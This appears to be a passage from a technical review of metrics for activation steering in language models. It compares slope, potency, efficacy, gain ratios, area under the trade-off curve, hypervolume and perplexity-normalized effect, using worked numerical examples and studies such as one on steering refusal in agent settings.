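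A straight line is a poor summary when the effect levels off or peaks. These three invented vectors have the same slope:

| Multiplier | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Saturating | −1.17 | −1.17 | −1.17 | 0 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.0 |
| Peaked | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

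The saturating vector's effect stops growing beyond a multiplier of 0.5. The peaked vector has the largest effect of the three, but loses three quarters of that effect between multipliers of 1 and 1.5.

With a peaked curve, the slope also depends heavily on the range. In Castillo and colleagues' SmolLM3 sweep, where the concept score peaks at a factor of 1.5, a fitted line has a slope of 0.50 over factors from 0 to 1 but −0.01 over the full range from 0 to 6. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), a software toolkit, plots a similar peak for PASTA, a method that steers a model's attention. Beyond a strength of about 10 to 15, the model followed instructions less well, although the steering was meant to improve instruction following. Ding and colleagues report that the effect of some methods rises and falls repeatedly as the coefficient changes.

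The slope is more reasonable in the setting Tan and colleagues designed it for. They use small multipliers, and they chose the logit difference partly because it should respond more linearly than a probability. They also tried other ranges and found much the same overall trends.

Even where the line fits well, doubling the vector's length doubles the slope without making a stronger effect possible. The slope also doesn't measure output quality. It compares the logits of two answer tokens, so it would be the same whether or not the steered model could still write coherent text.

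An average slope can also hide opposite effects. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half have a slope of −1, the average is 1. Tan and colleagues found datasets in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. Braun therefore also reports the share of questions on which steering lowers the logit difference.

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes each curve with two numbers instead of a slope: the largest effect and the rank correlation between the factor and the concept score. The steady vector in the table has a rank correlation of 1, and the peaked one has 0.79. The correlation depends on where the sweep ends but not on the vector's length. In the paper's final tests, the factor increases only until a measure of degradation passes 0.05, which keeps badly broken text from affecting either number.

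### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's *efficacy*, the largest effect it can have, from its *potency*, which describes how small a dose is needed for a given effect. The usual measure of potency is the EC50, the dose that gives half the maximum effect. As *Algebraic study of receptor-ligand systems* (2022) explains, a lower EC50 moves the dose–response curve to the left, while greater efficacy raises its top.

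The Hill equation, which *An unbiased metric of antiproliferative drug effect in vitro* (2016) uses for drugs that slow cell growth, includes both quantities. With the steering coefficient as the dose, it becomes

E(α) = E₀ + (E_max − E₀) · αʰ / (EC50ʰ + αʰ)

Here E₀ is the unsteered score, E_max is the level at which the curve flattens, and h sets how steep it is. At α = EC50 the fraction equals one half.

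Efficacy matters much more than potency when choosing between two vectors, because a less potent vector only needs a larger coefficient, but no coefficient can make up for low efficacy. Potency matters when someone reuses a coefficient in a new setting, where the same value may be too weak or too strong.

Khan and colleagues measured the smallest effective coefficient for each feature. This is a kind of potency that uses a fixed target instead of half the maximum effect. It is undefined for features that never reach the target, so averaging only the remaining features would make a layer look easier to steer than it is.

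A peaked curve reaches half of its maximum effect twice. In the SmolLM3 sweep, the curve crosses the halfway score of about 0.61 at a factor of 0.8, where quality is 1.10, and again between 3 and 4, where quality is below 0.1. The EC50 has to be the lower of the two factors, and a Hill equation fit should leave out the strengths beyond the peak.

### Why one gain ratio cannot separate the two

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, applied these ideas to models that researchers steer in ordinary chat and then use as agents, which work in a loop of calling tools and reading the results. Earlier work had summarized the change with a *gain ratio*:

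T = (effect of steering in the agent) / (effect of steering in chat)

A ratio of 0.5 at one coefficient can mean that the agent setting halved the efficacy or that it only reduced the potency. In an invented example, the chat curve has a maximum effect of 0.8 and an EC50 of 4. One possible agent curve has half that maximum and the same EC50, while another has the same maximum but an EC50 of 12. All three curves have h = 1.

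| α | Chat | Agent with half the efficacy | Gain ratio | Agent with triple the EC50 | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 36 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The two agents look identical at α = 4, so distinguishing them requires a sweep in both settings. Tripling the coefficient fully restores the effect in the agent with lower potency, but no coefficient fully restores it in the agent with lower efficacy.

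Pinto ran such sweeps for eight combinations of model and target, where the target was either more refusal or less. Two combinations failed a validity check. For the other six, the table gives the midpoint of the fitted curve in each setting, which serves as the EC50:

| Model and target | Chat midpoint | Agent midpoint | Agent ÷ chat | Range of gain ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
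| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Gemma-3-12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 | – |

In all five cases Pinto examined before adding Gemma, the range of gain ratios includes 1, so the agent setting seems to strengthen steering at one coefficient and weaken it at another. Nearly equal ratios can also come from opposite shifts in the midpoint. The agent setting raised Llama's midpoint and lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B steered toward refusal, yet Llama's ratio is 1.00 at a coefficient of 9 and Qwen's is 1.04 at 53.

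Averaging over coefficients doesn't solve the problem. For Llama, the gain ratio is 0.97 when calculated from the areas under the two dose–response curves and 1.11 when calculated at the largest coefficient. Neither confidence interval includes 1, so the two versions lead to opposite conclusions.

The midpoint clearly moved in five of the six combinations. The direction of the shift is more certain than its size, which varied up to threefold depending on the type of curve Pinto fitted. The agent needed more steering only in the Llama case, and the interval for that shift includes zero if the fit leaves out the highest coefficients.

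The study doesn't establish whether efficacy changed. The fitted maxima in the two settings agree to within 0.013, but when steering is meant to reduce refusal, the curve flattens at the lowest refusal rate the model reaches. Similar maxima therefore don't show how much refusal there was to remove.

One of the excluded combinations shows how a fitted midpoint can mislead. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B toward refusal in the agent setting, the response rose to 0.995 at a coefficient of 30, then fell to about zero at 43 because the text had collapsed. The fitted curve put the midpoint where the response was falling, which made the agent appear to need 20 units more than chat. The point where the response first passed halfway suggested that the agent needed about 4 units less than chat.

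Pinto designed an experiment that would change the agent's prompt format while keeping the task the same, but didn't run it. The cause of the shifts is therefore unknown, especially since the chat prompt included an instruction to comply and the agent prompt didn't. Pinto also planned to test whether properties of the training examples explain the differences between models, but had not yet done so. Pinto predicted that Gemma's midpoint would rise in the agent setting, but it fell.

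### Area under the trade-off curve

Slope, potency and efficacy all leave out quality. The area under the trade-off curve includes it. Let x be the quality lost, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it, and let y be the effect on the behavior. The trapezoid rule joins neighboring points with straight lines and adds up the area beneath them:

area = Σ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) · (yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁) / 2

The points have to be in order of x. If the curve folds back, *Quantifying the Multi-Scale Performance of Network Inference Algorithms* (2014) sorts the points before applying the rule. In a steering sweep, sorting can place a weak setting next to a very strong one with the same quality, so keeping only the Pareto frontier is safer.

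Suppose method A has an effect of 0.5 at every level of quality loss, and method B has an effect equal to x.

| Range of quality loss | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The methods tie over the full range, but A has the stronger effect at every loss below 0.5 and B at every loss above it. A user who can accept a loss of 0.2 gets an effect of 0.5 from A and 0.2 from B. The tie also depends on where the range ends. If it stops at 0.9, A leads by 0.45 to 0.405, although B has the stronger effect between 0.5 and 0.9.

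On this scale, the area is the average effect for a user whose acceptable loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Few users are like that, since most would never accept a loss of 0.9. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) makes the same objection to the area under a classifier's curve, which gives equal weight to every threshold, including those nobody will use.

Real steering curves cross too. On AxBench concepts, Xenos and colleagues found that their CCS method reached higher concept scores than any other method did at any fluency. But on all three models, Linear-AcT had higher concept scores than CCS over a short range of high fluency. The area under the curve over that range alone would rank Linear-AcT first, while the area over a wide range would probably favor CCS.

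#### Scaling the axes

Multiplying an axis by the same constant for every method changes all the areas in proportion, so the ranking stays the same. Other changes of scale, such as replacing perplexity with its logarithm, can reverse the ranking. If a different quality measure gives a loss of x² where the original gives x, the area for B rises to 0.67 and B beats A, but if it gives √x, the area for B falls to 0.33 and A beats B.

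Scaling each method by its own maximum is worse. Method A's maximum effect is 0.5, so dividing by it would double A's area to 1.0, while B's would stay at 0.5.

#### Filling in missing endpoints

Methods rarely cover the same range of quality loss. Suppose the weakest setting that a researcher tried for B already loses 0.4, so there are no results for B between 0 and 0.4. The comparison with A, whose area is 0.50, then depends on how the researcher fills the gap:

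| Treatment of the gap | Area for B | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Count the effect as zero | 0.42 | A |
| Draw a line from the unsteered model | 0.50 | Tie |
| Extend B's first tested effect back to zero loss | 0.58 | B |
| Divide the area by the width covered | 0.70 | B |

*DIRECT* (2026), a study of when robot planners should use a more expensive model, adds the cheapest and strongest models as endpoints. If a curve still doesn't span the range, it sets missing values on the left to zero and extends the last value to the right. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) divides by the width, which is harmless there because every curve covers the same range. For steering, a line from the unsteered model is the most natural choice, because a coefficient of 0 by definition has no effect and no quality loss, though testing a weaker setting would be better.

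### Hypervolume

*Hypervolume* measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a Pareto frontier covers. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, define it as the volume of all outcomes that are worse than some point on the frontier but better than a chosen *reference point*. With a concept score C and a quality score Q, it is an area:

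HV = Σ (Cᵢ − Cᵢ₋₁) · (Qᵢ − q₀)

The frontier points are ordered by increasing C, the reference point is (c₀, q₀), and the sum starts from C₀ = c₀. A single setting covers one rectangle, so we can compute a hypervolume for prompting even though it has no curve.

The choice of reference point can change which method ranks higher. Suppose a prompt scores 1.0 for concept and 1.5 for quality, and a steered model scores 1.6 and 1.0. With a reference point of (0, 0), the prompt covers an area of 1.5 and the steered model 1.6. With a reference point of (0, 0.5), the prompt covers 1.0 and the steered model 0.8.

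Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues note that researchers usually set the reference point to the worst value of each score. If a study of two methods takes those values from its own results, adding a third method with very low quality could lower the reference for quality from 0.5 to 0 and reverse the ranking of the first two. Using the worst possible value on each scale avoids this, as in the paper's model compression example, where the reference point is at the maximum error and the maximum cost.

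Hypervolume also favors methods with more tested settings, because it leaves out the area that untested points in between would add. For method B, with a reference point at zero effect and a quality loss of 1, testing at losses of 0, 0.5 and 1 gives a hypervolume of 0.25, and testing at every tenth gives 0.45. The trapezoid rule gives 0.50 in both cases. Comparing methods by hypervolume in the SteerScope benchmark from *Does Steering Break Your Model?* would therefore put FLAS, tested at five factors, at a disadvantage against methods tested at 14.

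Hypervolume can measure how much a new method adds to existing ones. In the example with a reference point of (0, 0), the prompt and the steered model together cover 2.1, which is 0.6 more than the prompt alone.

### Effect discounted by perplexity

von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, developed an early measure that combines effect and fluency over a whole sweep. At each strength, they divide the change in behavior by the relative increase in perplexity:

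PNE(α) = [p(α) − p(0)] / [PPL(α) / PPL(0)]

Here p(α) is the probability that an answer shows the concept, and PPL(α) is the steered model's perplexity on 128 high-quality conversations. If steering raises p by 0.5 and doubles the perplexity, the PNE is 0.25. The *perplexity-normalized effect size*, or PNES, is the highest PNE in the sweep minus the lowest. The sweep includes negative strengths, so a vector scores best if it can both add and remove the concept.

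Taking the difference between two extremes makes the measure sensitive to noise. The study tested 31 strengths on 64 prompts. If steering did nothing and half of the answers always showed the concept, each measured share would have a standard error of about 0.06. The gap between the highest and lowest of 31 independent shares would then average about 0.26, larger than many of the reported scores. Correlated errors would make the gap smaller, but von Rütte and colleagues recognized the problem and proposed fitting a smooth curve first:

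PNE(α) ≈ [tanh(bα) + d] / exp(cα²)

The formula here leaves out a constant for the unsteered perplexity. The numerator levels off at strong steering, and the denominator is based on the assumption that the logarithm of perplexity rises with the square of the strength. The fit reduces the influence of outliers, but it can't represent a concept that becomes rarer when steering is too strong, because the numerator never falls.

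The study used PNES to compare six concepts across four versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, three kinds of vector and four choices of how many layers to steer. The highest score was 1.00, for making the base Mistral model comply with or refuse requests. No setting scored above 0.24 for creativity.

PNES can rank results differently from a limit on perplexity. In the chat version of Llama 2, with perplexity kept below 10, steering moved the probability of a humorous answer from 0.26 to 0.84 and the probability of a high-quality answer from 0.28 to 0.95. Quality has the wider range (0.67 against 0.58) but the lower PNES (0.30 against 0.35). Doubling perplexity lowers PNES as much as halving the effect does, and the study gives no evidence that users would consider the two equally bad.

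### Which number fits which question

Few steering papers report an area or a hypervolume. Even studies that plot whole curves, such as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and the one by Xenos and colleagues, use a combined score or a quality gate to pick single settings. Raj uses three capability budgets to describe each curve at points that a user can interpret directly.

*Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding a vector, is one of the few papers to average over a sweep. It reports the mean, highest and lowest perplexity across all steering angles, and the average change from one angle to the next. Perplexities of 4, 4, 10 and 10 have the same mean and extremes as 4, 10, 4 and 10, but the average change is 2 in the first sequence and 6 in the second, so a small error in the angle is less likely to matter in the first.

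The best combined score describes only one point on the curve. For method A, the best harmonic mean of effect and remaining quality is 0.67, from an effect of 0.5 with no quality loss. For method B it is 0.50, from an effect of 0.5 with half the quality gone. A therefore wins on the best combined score, B wins on efficacy by 1.0 to 0.5, and the two tie on area. Each result is correct for a different question:

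| Number | Question |
|---|---|
| Steerability slope | How much does the behavior change per unit of mild steering? |
| Potency (EC50) | What strength gives half of the largest effect? |
| Efficacy | How strong can the behavior become, whatever the damage? |
| Area under the trade-off curve | What is the average effect over a range of quality losses? |
| Hypervolume | How many combinations of behavior and quality can the tested settings match or beat? |
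| PNES | How far can steering move the behavior both ways, after a discount for lost fluency? |
| Best combined score | How good is the best single setting, given fixed weights for behavior and quality? |

A team that will run its model at one strength needs either the best combined score or the effect at the lowest text quality it will accept, because it will never use the rest of the curve. The area under the curve suits a benchmark whose readers accept different levels of quality, provided that the range stops where the text becomes unusable and every method covers all of it.
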